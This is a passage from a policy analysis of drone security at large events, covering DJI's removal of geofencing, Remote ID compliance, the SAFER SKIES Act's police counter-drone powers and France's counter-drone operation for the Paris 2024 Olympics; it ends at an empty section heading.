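DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules. The voluntary system stopped pilots from flying near places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* adds nuclear power plants and wildfires to the list. Anyone with a good reason to fly there had to ask DJI for an unlocking licence, and DJI's staff reviewed each application by hand.

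On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its own map in the American app with official FAA data (DJI, 2025). The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app warns pilots but lets them fly. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier, and in November 2025 it announced that it would remove the blocks worldwide.

DJI's main argument is that the pilot is responsible for flying legally. In a second statement, DJI points out that regulators had more than ten years to make geofencing compulsory and chose Remote ID, automated flight approvals and training instead. DJI adds that a pilot could get the FAA's approval to fly near an airport almost instantly and then have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone, which also delayed police and rescue teams. It also says it based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always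 match the FAA's map, so pilots could not be sure where they were allowed to fly.

Both problems were real, but DJI could have kept the blocks and solved them by adopting the FAA's map and letting an FAA approval unlock the drone automatically. Neither statement mentions this option. DJI denies that the threat of an American ban influenced the decision, and the earlier change in Europe supports the denial.

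### What the critics said

Critics doubted that warnings would be enough. *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025), from the trade site The Droning Company, questioned whether some pilots were capable of following the rules. It pointed to a small DJI drone that had hit the wing of a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles.

The collision happened on 9 January, four days before the blocks ended, in airspace that the FAA had closed because of the fire. The pilot ignored or did not know about the closure, which supports the critics, but the old system had not stopped the flight either. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes DroneXL's explanation that a geofence can enforce a new temporary restriction only if the drone has gone online before the flight to fetch it.

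A 2018 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University provides better evidence for the critics. It compared recorded drone flights with the geofenced zones of the time. AVweb reported that the researchers found the zones "relatively ineffective" unless they restricted flight. Zones that only displayed a warning, or that the pilot could easily override, did little to deter anyone. DJI has since converted all its zones to that kind. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA led by researchers from the same university, warned that removing the blocks could lead to more flights over protected sites.

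### Flights before and after

The NFL's counts come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The league recorded 2,845 incursions in 2023 and, according to Flying's *NFL, MLB, Other Leagues Could Soon Get Counter-Drone Support*, more than 2,800 in 2024. The 2024 regular season ended eight days before DJI's change. The count was again about 2,800 in the 2025 season, the first after the change.

If the old blocks had kept out one in ten of the people who would otherwise have flown near a stadium, removing them should have added about 310 incursions. Two seasons of this size would typically differ by about 75 by chance alone, so an increase of 310 would have been noticeable, but there is no sign of one in the counts.

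This does not show that the blocks were useless. DJI's and Engadget's examples of blocked places do not include stadiums, so the old system may have done little there. Pilots had to update their app to get the new map, and some may have kept the old one for months. More police visits to pilots could have hidden a rise, and the published figures are rounded.

The other evidence is weaker. Officials told the Senate that incidents near airports and stadiums were increasing, but they were also asking for wider powers. DJI wrote in January 2025 that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it published no counts. Paterson and Khalil mention that several European airports had to ground flights later that year after repeated incursions, but they do not connect this with DJI.

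On 24 July 2024, when DJI's old blocks were still in place, the FAA closed the airspace over part of Indianapolis for an official visit, and ASSURE's sensors detected two DJI drones inside the closed area. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police. They could not account for the other, which was poorly placed to watch the site. DJI's geofencing had not prevented that flight. The drone's map may have been out of date, DJI may have unlocked the drone, or the zone may not have been on the map.

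Since DJI no longer blocks flights, keeping drones away from events depends more on penalties. The FAA lists fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 flights between 2023 and 2025. They include $14,790 for a flight near the stadium during the 2023 Super Bowl and $20,370 for one over people at a Florida music festival, where the drone hit a tree. The NFL alone counted about 8,400 incursions over three seasons in the same period, so a pilot who strayed near a stadium had little reason to expect a fine.

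A faster procedure took effect on 17 April 2026. Police can report a violation to the FAA as it happens, and a first-time offender can get a reduced penalty by admitting liability and giving up the right to appeal, according to Zoldi in *The Nightmare Scenario Is Already Here*.

### What a geofence needs in order to work

A geofence is a simple program. For it to work, the drone must find its position, compare it with a stored list of closed areas, check whether the user has permission, and, if not, refuse to take off or stop at the boundary.

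Geofencing depends on the drone's position, which usually comes from satellite navigation. Without a satellite fix, the software has no position to check against its list of restricted zones. This seldom matters for careless pilots, most of whom fly outdoors with a good signal. But a drone that steers entirely by camera may never calculate its coordinates.

Geofencing works at an event only if the drone's list of restricted zones is current. An old list still covers airports because they don't move, but event restrictions are temporary. The FAA issued nearly 250 of them for the World Cup, and a drone that last went online in May would have had few of them stored. A one-day festival depends even more on every pilot having updated that week.

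DJI's geofencing works only if nobody has altered the drone's software. Paterson and Khalil note that users can disable or bypass built-in limits. Few hobbyists would bother, but someone planning an attack has a strong reason to.

Finally, a manufacturer must be willing to install the limits and keep them. DJI's decision removed them from most new consumer drones in the countries concerned. A drone built from parts has a geofence only if its builder adds one.

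Geofencing therefore restrains people who don't know or don't care where they are flying, but does little against someone who has prepared. Its advantage over radio equipment is that it runs on the drone and does not need the control link. A consumer drone that follows its owner by camera would still obey a block if it had a satellite position, whereas a jammer might only make it fly home. So geofencing can restrict a shop-bought drone that is flying autonomously, but not one that somebody has built or altered.

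### What Remote ID broadcasts

Remote ID leaves the drone free to fly but makes it identify itself. According to ASSURE, a drone must send out these details by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth:

- a unique identifier
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and speed
- the position of the controller or, if the owner has added a separate broadcasting module, the take-off point
- the time
- whether it is in an emergency, if the maker built Remote ID in

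Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal. Only the FAA can match the identifier to a registered owner, and it passes the name to police and security agencies on request. A drone with neither built-in Remote ID nor a module may fly only in areas the FAA has approved for such flights.

Remote ID has some of the same weaknesses as geofencing. It needs an honest owner, unaltered equipment and a known position, and a self-built drone broadcasts only if the builder adds a module. It also needs a receiver within range, which ASSURE puts at 10 miles (16 km) or less. DHS engineers estimate that a full stadium's radio noise cuts the range of radio sensors in general to 30 per cent of normal. If the same were true of Remote ID, its range would be at most 3 miles, just short of the edge of a World Cup stadium's closed zone. The United States also has no national network of receivers.

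Switching off Remote ID is a separate federal offence, and police also use other detection methods, according to FAA's *Authorities Crack Down on Illegal Drone Use Around Coors Field During Games*. Remote ID does not depend on the control link, so a compliant drone that steers itself still broadcasts a radio signal, but an attacker has no reason to comply.

### How many drones comply

In mid-April 2025, more than a year after the FAA began enforcing its Remote ID rule, 40 per cent of drone registrations had Remote ID, according to FAA figures that ASSURE obtained. The share was 50 per cent among the 415,095 drones registered for commercial and other non-recreational flying, and 31 per cent among the 456,169 recreational registrations.

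The share in the air could be higher or lower. Many registered drones are old models that nobody flies anymore, and new ones usually have Remote ID built in. But the figures leave out unregistered drones, and some owners never register drones they are required to, according to testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2024). A recreational owner also registers once for all their drones, so the recreational figures count people more than aircraft.

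Americans who fly a drone weighing less than 250 grams purely for fun don't have to register it or broadcast Remote ID. This exemption covers DJI's 151-gram Neo 2, which can follow a person without a controller. Japan requires Remote ID for drones weighing 100 grams or more.

A broadcast also doesn't show whether a flight is legal. ASSURE's researchers recorded 1,120 flights in controlled airspace near three smaller airports in Indiana and Florida and looked for each one in the FAA's automated approval system. They found no match for 744 (66 per cent). Some of those pilots may have held another kind of permit, and others probably had none. The Coast Guard team in Santa Clara could clear a drone in moments because it had both the serial number and a list of approved flights.

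### The "careless and clueless"

Micheal Torphy of the FBI called Remote ID a "99 percent solution" because about 99.5 per cent of the people his agents encounter are merely "careless and clueless", according to SmarterArticles. That share depends on whom agents manage to find. If they were five times as likely to reach a careless pilot as one whose drone sends no signal, and all of the remaining 0.5 per cent flew such drones, the true share of pilots flying them would be about 2.5 per cent. Those pilots would still be a small minority, and they might not be dangerous.

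Like flight restrictions, geofencing and Remote ID leave defenders with fewer harmless flights to investigate, as Paterson and Khalil argue. If ordinary drones stay away or broadcast their identity, guards can treat an unidentified drone near a sensitive site as potentially hostile.

How well this works depends on how many people comply. FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn’t keeping pace with demand* reports Torphy's figures of nearly 1,700 unauthorised drones detected during the World Cup and more than 400 mitigation actions. Suppose one of 1,700 drones was hostile and did not broadcast, and that receivers picked up every broadcast.

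| Share of harmless drones that broadcast | Harmless drones that do not | Chance that a drone without a broadcast is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,699 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 40% | about 1,020 | 1 in 1,020 |
| 90% | about 170 | 1 in 170 |
| 99.5% | about 8 | 1 in 9 |

Of registrations, 40 per cent have Remote ID, so a commander can infer very little from the lack of a broadcast. Guards who followed the advice to treat drones that don't broadcast as potentially hostile would be wrong more than a thousand times for every time they were right. Raising the share with Remote ID helps mostly when it is already high, because each further percentage point then removes a larger part of the remaining drones that don't broadcast.

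The same arithmetic applies to the decision to bring a drone down. In the earlier example of a packed stand, which used invented figures, a commander needed evidence about six times as likely to come from an attacker as from a hobbyist. If at least five in six harmless drones broadcast, a missing broadcast would be enough on its own. At 40 per cent, a missing broadcast is only 1.7 times as likely to come from an attacker.

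These numbers are based on the assumption that an attacker does not broadcast Remote ID. Someone with an ordinary consumer drone might leave it on, and a security operator who dismissed every identified flight would then miss the attack. This is one reason the FBI sent two or three officers to the pilot during the World Cup. They interviewed the pilot and decided whether there was a threat, as Torphy told Magill (2026) in *FBI, DHS Take On the Challenge of Building Counter-UAS System*.

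A geofence prevents some of the harmless flights. If it kept half of the careless pilots away, police would have half as many people to visit, and any drone that appeared would be about twice as likely to be hostile. It would also work at events that have no receivers or police teams.

### Restrictions on foreign-made drones

The Federal Communications Commission's December 2025 restrictions stop DJI from selling new models in the United States. According to the Center for Internet Security, the national security determination behind the restrictions lists World Cup and Olympic venues as possible targets for surveillance, data theft and destructive attacks by drone.

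The restrictions may reduce the flow of data to China, but they are poorly suited to protecting a crowd. They do not ground the drones Americans already own. They also depend on where a drone comes from, so an American model with the same abilities remains legal. Paterson and Khalil add that the ban does not affect other countries and may hurt police forces and rescue services that rely on DJI.

The restrictions could also make defenders' work harder. ASSURE found that DJI models dominated the flights it recorded, so a radio detector or takeover system that handles DJI's signals covers most of the traffic. If buyers spread out over many smaller brands, equipment makers will have more signals to keep up with. The restrictions make some self-steering models harder to buy, but they do not limit self-steering itself. The police drones that flew over Dallas during the World Cup could avoid obstacles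 and follow a person too.

### Safety features as a condition of sale

Paterson and Khalil want governments to require geofencing and Remote ID in every drone on the market. Government inspectors, not the manufacturer, would check that the features work. Customs officers would seize drones without these features, and distributors who sold them would face heavy penalties. The major markets would have to agree on one standard, because otherwise manufacturers would build for the most lenient country and sell to the others online. The proposal is modeled on Australia's social media rules, which require platforms to check users' ages to operate there, wherever the company is based.

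This proposal would fix the weakness that DJI's decision exposed, because a company could no longer remove the blocks on its own. But Paterson and Khalil overstate how much of it already exists when they write that European, British, American and Japanese rules all require geofencing. If American rules did, DJI could not have replaced its blocks with warnings. The United States requires Remote ID, and Europe requires many drones to warn the pilot, which is a weaker requirement than making them refuse to fly.

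A compulsory block would bring back the delays that DJI complained about, unless an official approval unlocked the drone immediately. Broadcasters and police fly legally over events, and emergency teams cannot wait. Governments would also have to publish each temporary airspace closure in a form that every drone could read, and makers would have to ensure that drones downloaded it before take-off.

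Such a rule could require the onboard subject-following and route-planning functions of consumer drones to respect closed areas, though Paterson and Khalil do not discuss this. They accept that no product standard covers drones that people make themselves. For those, they propose a shared database of prohibited designs for 3D-printed parts. File-sharing sites and printer makers would use it to block those designs, as some already do for guns. Many drone parts have innocent uses, so they want to keep the list narrow. The database would not cover the software that lets a drone steer itself.

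### The FAA's planned rule for fixed sites

In 2016 Congress told the FAA to create a way for the owners of sensitive sites to request limits on drone flights overhead. The agency published its proposal in May 2026 (FAA, 2026). Owners of permanent facilities in 16 sectors, including energy, transport and commercial facilities, could apply, but they would have to show that their sites were vulnerable to drones and that other protective steps were not enough. The public would then have at least 30 days to comment on each application.

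The restriction would only mark a boundary on a map, without geofencing the site or allowing the owner to detect or stop drones. The FAA expects law-abiding pilots to stay away, which would help police recognise the flights that deserve attention. Some commercial operators could still cross if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and took the shortest practicable route. A stricter version would protect military and intelligence sites and others facing a credible threat.

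The FAA estimates that the scheme would cost $21 million to $31 million a year if more than 9,000 sites took part, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. That is cheap compared with a radar, but the benefit depends on pilots obeying.

The legal boundary applies to the operator whether or not the drone steers itself. A self-steering drone that crossed it without broadcasting would break the rule. That would give police grounds to investigate if they noticed the drone, but the rule would not help them notice it.

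The plan adds little for public events. Airspace within three miles of major American stadiums is already closed from an hour before to an hour after an NFL or Major League Baseball game. The trade site DRONELIFE reported that the proposal covers fixed facilities, not temporary events, so a festival in a field could not apply and would still need a temporary flight restriction.

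## The SAFER SKIES Act: who may stop a drone in the United States

A closed zone makes a drone flight illegal, but it does not give the people guarding a stadium the right to bring the drone down. American law counts a drone as an aircraft, so anyone who shoots one down or takes over its controls may break the laws against sabotaging or seizing aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes other legal risks. Jamming can break laws that protect radio communications and satellites, and taking over a control link can count as computer hacking. Even detecting a drone can be illegal, because reading the signals between it and its pilot may violate the Wiretap Act, which bans intercepting private communications.

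In 2018 Congress exempted DHS and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, from these criminal laws when they protect certain sites and events. The Defense and Energy departments have similar powers, according to *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Hardee and Torphy (2025), of the Justice Department and the FBI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Congress had extended the temporary 2018 law 12 times without changing it. At the Boston Marathon in April 2024, officers took control of a drone in mid-air near the finish line, landed it and checked whether it was dangerous. Local police could not have done this on their own authority.

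### What the 121,000 requests were

Wiegmann (2022), a Justice Department official, told a Senate committee that state, local and federal officials had asked for a risk assessment and rating for more than 121,000 events, and that the FBI had run counter-drone operations at 70. A rating could lead to drone protection, but most of the requests were probably for events where nobody had a particular worry about drones. CSIS writes that since 2018 stadiums and other venues have asked the FBI and DHS for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times. The 121,000 matches Wiegmann's count, which is of officials' requests for ratings, not of venues that were refused protection.

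The later figures are hard to reconcile. Hardee and Torphy counted 73 FBI operations by July 2025, only three more than in 2022. That is hard to believe, since the events they list as covered include the Super Bowl and New Year's Eve in Times Square, which take place every year. They also say the FBI protected 0.05 per cent of more than 240,000 eligible events, but 73 of 240,000 is 0.03 per cent. A total of 73 is about 11 events a year, far fewer than the 45 implied by officials' testimony to the Senate at the same hearing. By any of these counts, the FBI protected fewer than one eligible event in a thousand.

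Federal protection was also far from complete where it existed. At the 73 events, the FBI detected 1,210 illegal drones, found the pilot of 377 and tried to stop 173 by technical means. Those two groups may overlap, so in at least 660 cases agents neither found the pilot nor tried to stop the drone.

### What Congress changed

The SAFER SKIES Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It lets trained officers from state, local, tribal and territorial police forces and prison agencies detect drones, warn their pilots, and jam, take over, confiscate or destroy the drones. The drone must pose a credible threat to people, to a venue for large gatherings, to critical infrastructure or to a prison. Federal agencies, previously limited to guarding listed sites and events, may now also act to enforce the law or protect the public.

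Congress gave the Justice Department and DHS 180 days to write the detailed rules. That deadline fell on 16 June 2026, five days after the World Cup began. The departments issued an interim final rule two weeks late, on 1 July, which took effect immediately, and they accepted comments on it until 4 September, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). There was no public sign of a final rule in early December, so the interim rule appears to remain in force.

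Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, the federal powers expire on 30 September 2031 and those of state and local agencies on 31 December 2031. The two dates probably explain why accounts of the expiry differ. Unless Congress renews the federal powers, local police will be allowed to stop drones for three months after the FBI's authority ends. Local officers who work as temporary federal officers, as about 60 did at the World Cup, would lose that role in September.

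### When an officer may act

The rule, which CustomsMobile (2026) republishes in full, defines a credible threat as one that would lead a reasonable person with the officer's training to see "an articulable risk", meaning a risk the officer can put into words. Evidence can include intelligence, flight in closed airspace, a direct approach to the protected place, evasive movement or an object attached to the drone. Repeated flights at the same place can support the decision to stop a drone, but the officer also needs a current sign that this particular drone is a risk. The officer may not count activity that the First Amendment protects, such as filming a demonstration, towards that decision.

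Nearly all the drones officers detected at the World Cup would have met one of these criteria because they were in closed airspace. One sign can be enough if it is strong, but flying in closed airspace is weak evidence of an attack when none of 700 seized drones was reported to carry a weapon. The rule addresses this with a second test, proportionality. Officers must use the least disruptive method that works, warn the pilot first if they have the time and equipment, and avoid any action that would endanger the public more than the drone does. Landing a hobbyist's drone by protocol takeover could easily pass this test, but ramming it over a full stand would fail.

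Only a certified operator who also holds the FAA's licence for flying drones commercially may launch the countermeasure. A commander can order the operator to hold back, but cannot order action against a drone that the operator believes does not meet the tests. A police force may not punish an operator for refusing in good faith. The operator or a colleague must also make a reasonable effort to check that the target is not an authorised aircraft. A check of this kind failed near Fort Hancock, where soldiers acting under separate military powers shot down a border agency's drone.

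When federal and local teams cover the same event, a federal agency leads. A local force that does not accept that agency's coordination may not run counter-drone operations there.

### Two certificates and two equipment lists

The rule sets different training requirements for detecting drones and for stopping them. Officers who want to detect drones by intercepting their signals, or to warn pilots, take a free online course and automatically receive a certificate when they pass. That certificate also lets them confiscate a drone on the ground under the Act. Officers who jam, take over or destroy drones need a second certificate, from a two-week residential course at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama. This second certificate covers only the types of equipment on which the officer has trained. No other body can issue either certificate.

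Equipment needs approval too. Six federal bodies, including the Pentagon and the FCC, jointly keep a list of permitted categories of technology and a list of specific products. Until the second list has products in a category, police may use any product in that category, provided the operator has the certificate and the manufacturer's training. The lists are on an FBI portal for law enforcement, so stadium owners and journalists cannot see them.

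For equipment that transmits, police also need permission from the FCC. The FCC's order of 2 July, *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), gives this permission nationwide, but only for products on the second list. A force that bought a jammer in a permitted category before the list included any jammers would meet the interim rule's equipment requirement, but would need separate FCC permission to switch it on. The nationwide permission lasts 180 days, until about 29 December 2026, so unless the FCC replaces it, local police will have no general permission to jam on New Year's Eve.

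### The paperwork

Each operation in which police might stop a drone involves a series of filings, most of them through a single federal website.

| When | What the police force must do |
|---|---|
| Every year | Renew a written policy that its lawyers have reviewed |
| 30 days before | Notify the FBI, DHS, the FAA and the FCC, with dates, place and equipment |
| 7 days before | Submit an operations plan signed by a senior official and certified by a lawyer |
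| Within 5 minutes of activating the equipment | Tell the FAA's contact point for air traffic control, and again when the action ends |
| Within 48 hours | Report any drone stopped or confiscated under the Act, and the end of any operation it had announced |
| Twice a year | Summarise all operations, including requests for protection from airports and infrastructure owners that it could not meet |

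The force must notify the FBI and DHS but does not need their approval, and it can go ahead if neither replies. The FAA can still restrict the airspace, and the FCC must have authorised the transmitter. If a drone is about to endanger lives and there is no time to coordinate, trained officers may stop it first and file the notices within two hours.

A force that knowingly skips the federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation or the loss of its powers. Officials will not fine a force for a first late or missing report if the force acted in good faith and admits the mistake.

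### Privacy

The Act lets police intercept a drone's signals without the pilot's consent and without the court order that wiretap law normally requires. To find a dangerous drone, a receiver often has to process the signals of every drone in range, including those flown by journalists, surveyors and families in a park. These signals may include video of people on the ground.

Under the departments' rule, officers may intercept only what they need, must set their equipment as narrowly as they can, and must delete signals from drones that turn out to be harmless. They may keep other records of control signals for no more than 180 days, unless an investigation, a lawsuit, an ongoing security operation or another law requires longer. They may not share the signals for investigations unrelated to drones. Each force must keep a searchable log of its actions for six years and tell the public that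 it may use these powers.

These limits are detailed, but their enforcement is weaker than that of the aviation rules. The $100,000 fine applies to failures to coordinate with federal agencies, not to privacy violations, for which a police force risks an audit or the suspension of its certificates. The rule gives drone owners no new right to sue. Police may not use the powers "solely" to monitor people exercising First Amendment rights, so they could still use them at a protest if the operation also had a security purpose. The 180-day limit does not cover radar and camera records, because police collect them without intercepting anything.

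The attorney general must report to Congress by 18 December 2026 on which agencies hold certificates, how often they stopped drones and whether any aviation incidents resulted. The main report must be unclassified.

*Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls on civil-liberties grounds for limits on armed police drones before they become common. The article is not about the SAFER SKIES Act, which allows force only against unmanned aircraft. But a police force that buys interceptors under the Act will own drones made to hit things, and state legislators could reasonably ask what else it may do with them.

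### The mobile industry's case against police jamming

For trained officers, the Act suspends several criminal laws, including those on aircraft sabotage, hacking and wiretapping. It does not suspend section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio communications. On 2 July the FCC's wireless bureau ruled that police jamming under the SAFER SKIES Act does not violate section 333. The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* explains that section 333 does not bind the federal government, and that the bureau extended this exemption to police who work under federal oversight.

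CTIA, the trade association of the American mobile phone industry, asked the FCC on 3 August to reconsider this ruling and three related decisions. According to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA makes two legal arguments. The first is that Congress could have added section 333 to the list but did not, so the FCC cannot add it. The second is that the federal government's immunity covers only those who act as its agents, while the interim rule describes local police as acting independently.

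CTIA is right about the wording. The list omits section 333, and under the interim rule a local force at a shared event "acts under its own certified authority". The strongest argument against CTIA is that the statute expressly permits trained officers to interfere with the radio communications that control a drone. If section 333 still applied in full, Congress would have given local police a power that was illegal to use. A court could accept this argument and still reject the bureau's theory of borrowed immunity.

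CTIA wants a monitored pilot programme before police start jamming, advance notice to the phone companies affected, and a contact who can order a jammer off at once. These requests are reasonable for a stadium, where tens of thousands of people may need to call for help during the emergency that led police to use the jammer. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, welcome the Act but also support protections against interference. Replies to CTIA's petitions were due by 29 September.

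The outcome will matter most for drones flown by radio, so a city preparing for radio-silent drones loses little if CTIA wins.

### Sixty-one officers

By 1 July 2026 the FBI's school had trained 61 state and local officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. At least 31 of those agencies therefore had only one officer trained there. PERF reported in May that classes had at most 16 students, and the school gave priority to World Cup cities.

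One trained officer is not enough to protect an event. Charles Werner, who directs the nonprofit DroneResponders, told FedScoop that several departments with one trained officer each needed 16 hours of coverage but managed only six, because the officer had other duties. At that rate, a department needs three trained officers. Werner counts about 340 metropolitan cities, which would need just over 1,000 officers in total. The FBI expects to train 250 more by the end of the next fiscal year, in September 2027, enough for about 83 teams of three.

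The school could teach more than that. One classroom running 16-student courses back to back would produce 416 graduates a year. At that rate, it would take about two and a half years to train enough people for the 340 cities. By then, some of the first graduates would have moved to other jobs.

There is wide agreement that more training places are needed. A bipartisan group of 29 governors has asked federal agencies to expand the training (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). Crenshaw and Roberti object to a single training site, although the interim rule already lets the attorney general approve courses at other federal training centres. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, has said his department is looking for ways to put its own money into the school.

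More training places may not be enough. Matt Whitehead of the White House National Security Council compared counter-drone teams to bomb squads, which are expensive and need constant practice to be good. If that is right, a few busy regional teams would do better than one officer in every city. Under the interim rule, a certified force can protect an event for a neighbouring force that has no certificates or equipment, and a state police team could cover the summer's festivals under a standing agreement. Contractors may repair the equipment and help with training, but they may not operate it against a drone.

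### What a stadium owner may still not do

The Act gave no new powers to stadium owners, concert promoters, sports leagues or private guards. They may not jam a drone, take it over, ram it, shoot it or catch it in flight, even over their own seats. In 2025 Hardee and Torphy suggested that Congress let owners of critical infrastructure use approved detection equipment. Congress instead asked the attorney general to advise whether owners need wider powers, which is why police must count the requests they turn down.

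The table sets out who may use each tool, and whether the tool has any effect on a radio-silent drone.

| Tool | Owner or private guard | Police | Works on a radio-silent drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and microphones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radar | Yes, usually with an FCC licence | Yes, usually with an FCC licence | Yes |
| Remote ID receiver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Receiver that intercepts control signals | No | With the online certificate | No |
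| Jamming the control link, protocol takeover | No | With the FBI course | No |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | No | With the FBI course | Only if the drone uses satellites |
| Nets fired in flight, interceptor drones, projectiles | No | With the FBI course | Yes |
| Netting fixed to a building | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hardest distinction is between receivers that pick up Remote ID, which is a public broadcast, and other radio detectors, whose legal risk depends on how much of a signal they capture. Police will learn the difference in the online course. Stadium owners have no such course and need a lawyer's advice on the product they are buying.

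A mistake could also affect the police. They are not allowed to rely on control signals that a private company intercepted without legal authority, so they may be unable to use an alert from the wrong kind of detector. Police generally cannot give the stadium's control room a live feed of signals they have intercepted, but they can share radar and camera tracks freely.

Owners can still watch the sky, send a guard to ask a pilot to land, and call the police, who can seize a drone on the ground under their ordinary powers without a new certificate. A promoter can also ask the local force to request federal help. The Act told the departments to plan a scheme for reimbursing federal agencies that protect events the government does not run, so organisers may one day have to pay for that help.

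### Radio-silent drones and small events

At a House hearing in December 2024, Representative Carlos Gimenez pointed out that some techniques for stopping drones would not work on AI-steered drones, and asked whether the government could physically knock them down. A Customs and Border Protection official declined to answer in public, Magill reported.

The Act lets trained officers use reasonable force against any drone that poses a credible threat, including one that flies without a pilot's signal. It is less clear whether they have approved equipment that can stop such a drone, because the lists of approved equipment are on a restricted portal. According to the FCC, the departments said they would start with products that federal agencies already use. DHS bought a net-carrying interceptor for every World Cup stadium, so interceptors of that type are likely candidates for the lists. Officers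 would also need to have trained on them.

Detection is legally much simpler. Radar, cameras and microphones intercept no communications, so they do not raise the wiretap problem and the interim rule does not apply to them. A police force or a festival can use them without a certificate, an operations plan or 30 days' notice, although a radar still needs its licence and, near an airport, coordination with the FAA. These sensors have the fewest legal restrictions, and they are also the ones that can find a radio-silent drone. Trials of them suggest that the practical obstacles are money and skill.

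A radio-silent drone is harder for an officer to assess because it sends no serial number to check. Failure to respond to a warning counts as evidence of a threat, but a drone that steers itself may have no operator to receive the warning. The officer can judge only by its path, its shape and anything hanging from it. Physical force is usually the only way to stop such a drone, so the officer must also weigh the danger of falling debris. The officer has to do all this in the time World Cup officials said they had, about 90 seconds.

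The filing deadlines suit large venues better than small events. A stadium can obtain a standing plan for up to 365 days, though the police must still coordinate each match with the FAA and report on it separately. A music festival that has its permits months ahead can meet the 30-day and 7-day deadlines. A victory parade, a vigil or a protest often comes together within days. Police may then file late if they explain why, but the agencies need time for their checks, and the police force must already have trained officers.

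The emergency exception does not fill this gap, because it is only for forces that have certified operators and approved equipment. Officers with just the online certificate may not interfere with a drone in flight under any circumstances. Breaking the rule would not automatically expose them to prosecution, since the attorney general would decide whether the Act still protected them, but few officers would want to take that risk. A force whose officers have only this certificate may therefore track a radio-silent drone by radar and move people out of its path, but it may not launch a net to stop the drone.

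## The Paris Olympics and police powers in Europe

France leaves the task of stopping drones to the state, whereas in the United States each local police force needs its own trained officers before it can stop one. At the 2024 Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games, the French air force coordinated a single national counter-drone operation, and the police and the gendarmerie, a military police force, dealt with the pilots.

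### One command for the Paris Games

France restricted the airspace around the 2024 Games in layers. For the opening ceremony on 26 July, a boat parade of athletes on the Seine, it closed the airspace within about 150 km of Paris for the evening. Temporary restricted and prohibited zones covered the competition sites. A briefing by the French air force, the Armée de l'Air et de l'Espace, lists its duties there as identifying anything approaching, diverting or neutralising anything dangerous, and coordinating the counter-drone work of all the ministries. Drone pilots in Paris needed a permit, and the authorities had told amateurs well in advance that they would not get one for the Games, according to CBS News' *2024 Paris Olympics security challenges include 53 intercepted drones*.

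The national counter-drone centre was at Villacoublay air base, just outside Paris, and a second centre at the Paris police headquarters worked under it. *JOP 2024*, a French defence ministry press notice (Ministère des Armées, 2024), announced about 15 heavy systems and several dozen light teams. The army, the navy, the interior ministry, the Paris airports, and British and German units contributed equipment.

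That equipment included missile batteries and fighter jets, which were meant to defend against aircraft and were of little use against a camera drone. Two additional radars, one in Paris and one in Marseille, improved the detection of small drones. To stop them, the air force had chosen PARADE, a system that locates drones and jams their radio and GPS signals, according to a deputy's written question to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

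Planners practised for the Games for years. The Ministère des Armées' *The Anti-Drone fight* lists a European summit, the 14 July parades, the Pope's visit to Marseille and the 2023 Rugby World Cup as rehearsals. At the rugby tournament, the military jammed 24 drones across 48 matches, and none of the pilots meant any harm. In March 2024, the air force held a five-day exercise to test the PARADE counter-drone system.

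### What France counted

The best official record, the Ministère des Armées' *JOP 2024 : bilan de la sécurisation aérienne* (2024), reports that officers caught 85 drone pilots during the Olympics and Paralympics, mainly tourists who did not know the rules. It gives no total for drones detected or jammed. The 90 "interceptions" it mentions were made by jets, helicopters and other military aircraft, so they are not a count of drones brought down.

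Three days before the opening ceremony, Prime Minister Gabriel Attal said that security forces were intercepting an average of six drones a day, according to Mediapart's *France intercepts 6 drones a day near Olympic sites, PM says*. About a week into the Games, the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, put the total near Olympic sites at 53. Neither figure is broken down into drones stopped by jammers and drones landed by their pilots when police arrived.

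Six drones a day over the 29 days of competition would total about 170, so the 85 arrests would mean that officers reached roughly half of the pilots. At the 2026 World Cup, American officers seized about 44 per cent of the drones they detected. The French share is a rough estimate because Attal's average dates from before the Games, but it suggests that a military command did not do much better than the fragmented American system at the last step, reaching the pilot.

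An incident on 4 September shows how the chain of command worked. Equipment protecting Charles de Gaulle airport detected a drone of unknown model near a prison. A gendarmerie supervisor alerted the local police command, the centre at police headquarters and the centre at Villacoublay. Police then caught two pilots who were delivering contraband to the prison. It is encouraging that the equipment detected a drone it could not identify, but the ministry does not explain how it did so. The arrests also depended on the pilots being nearby.

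### What the French reviews found

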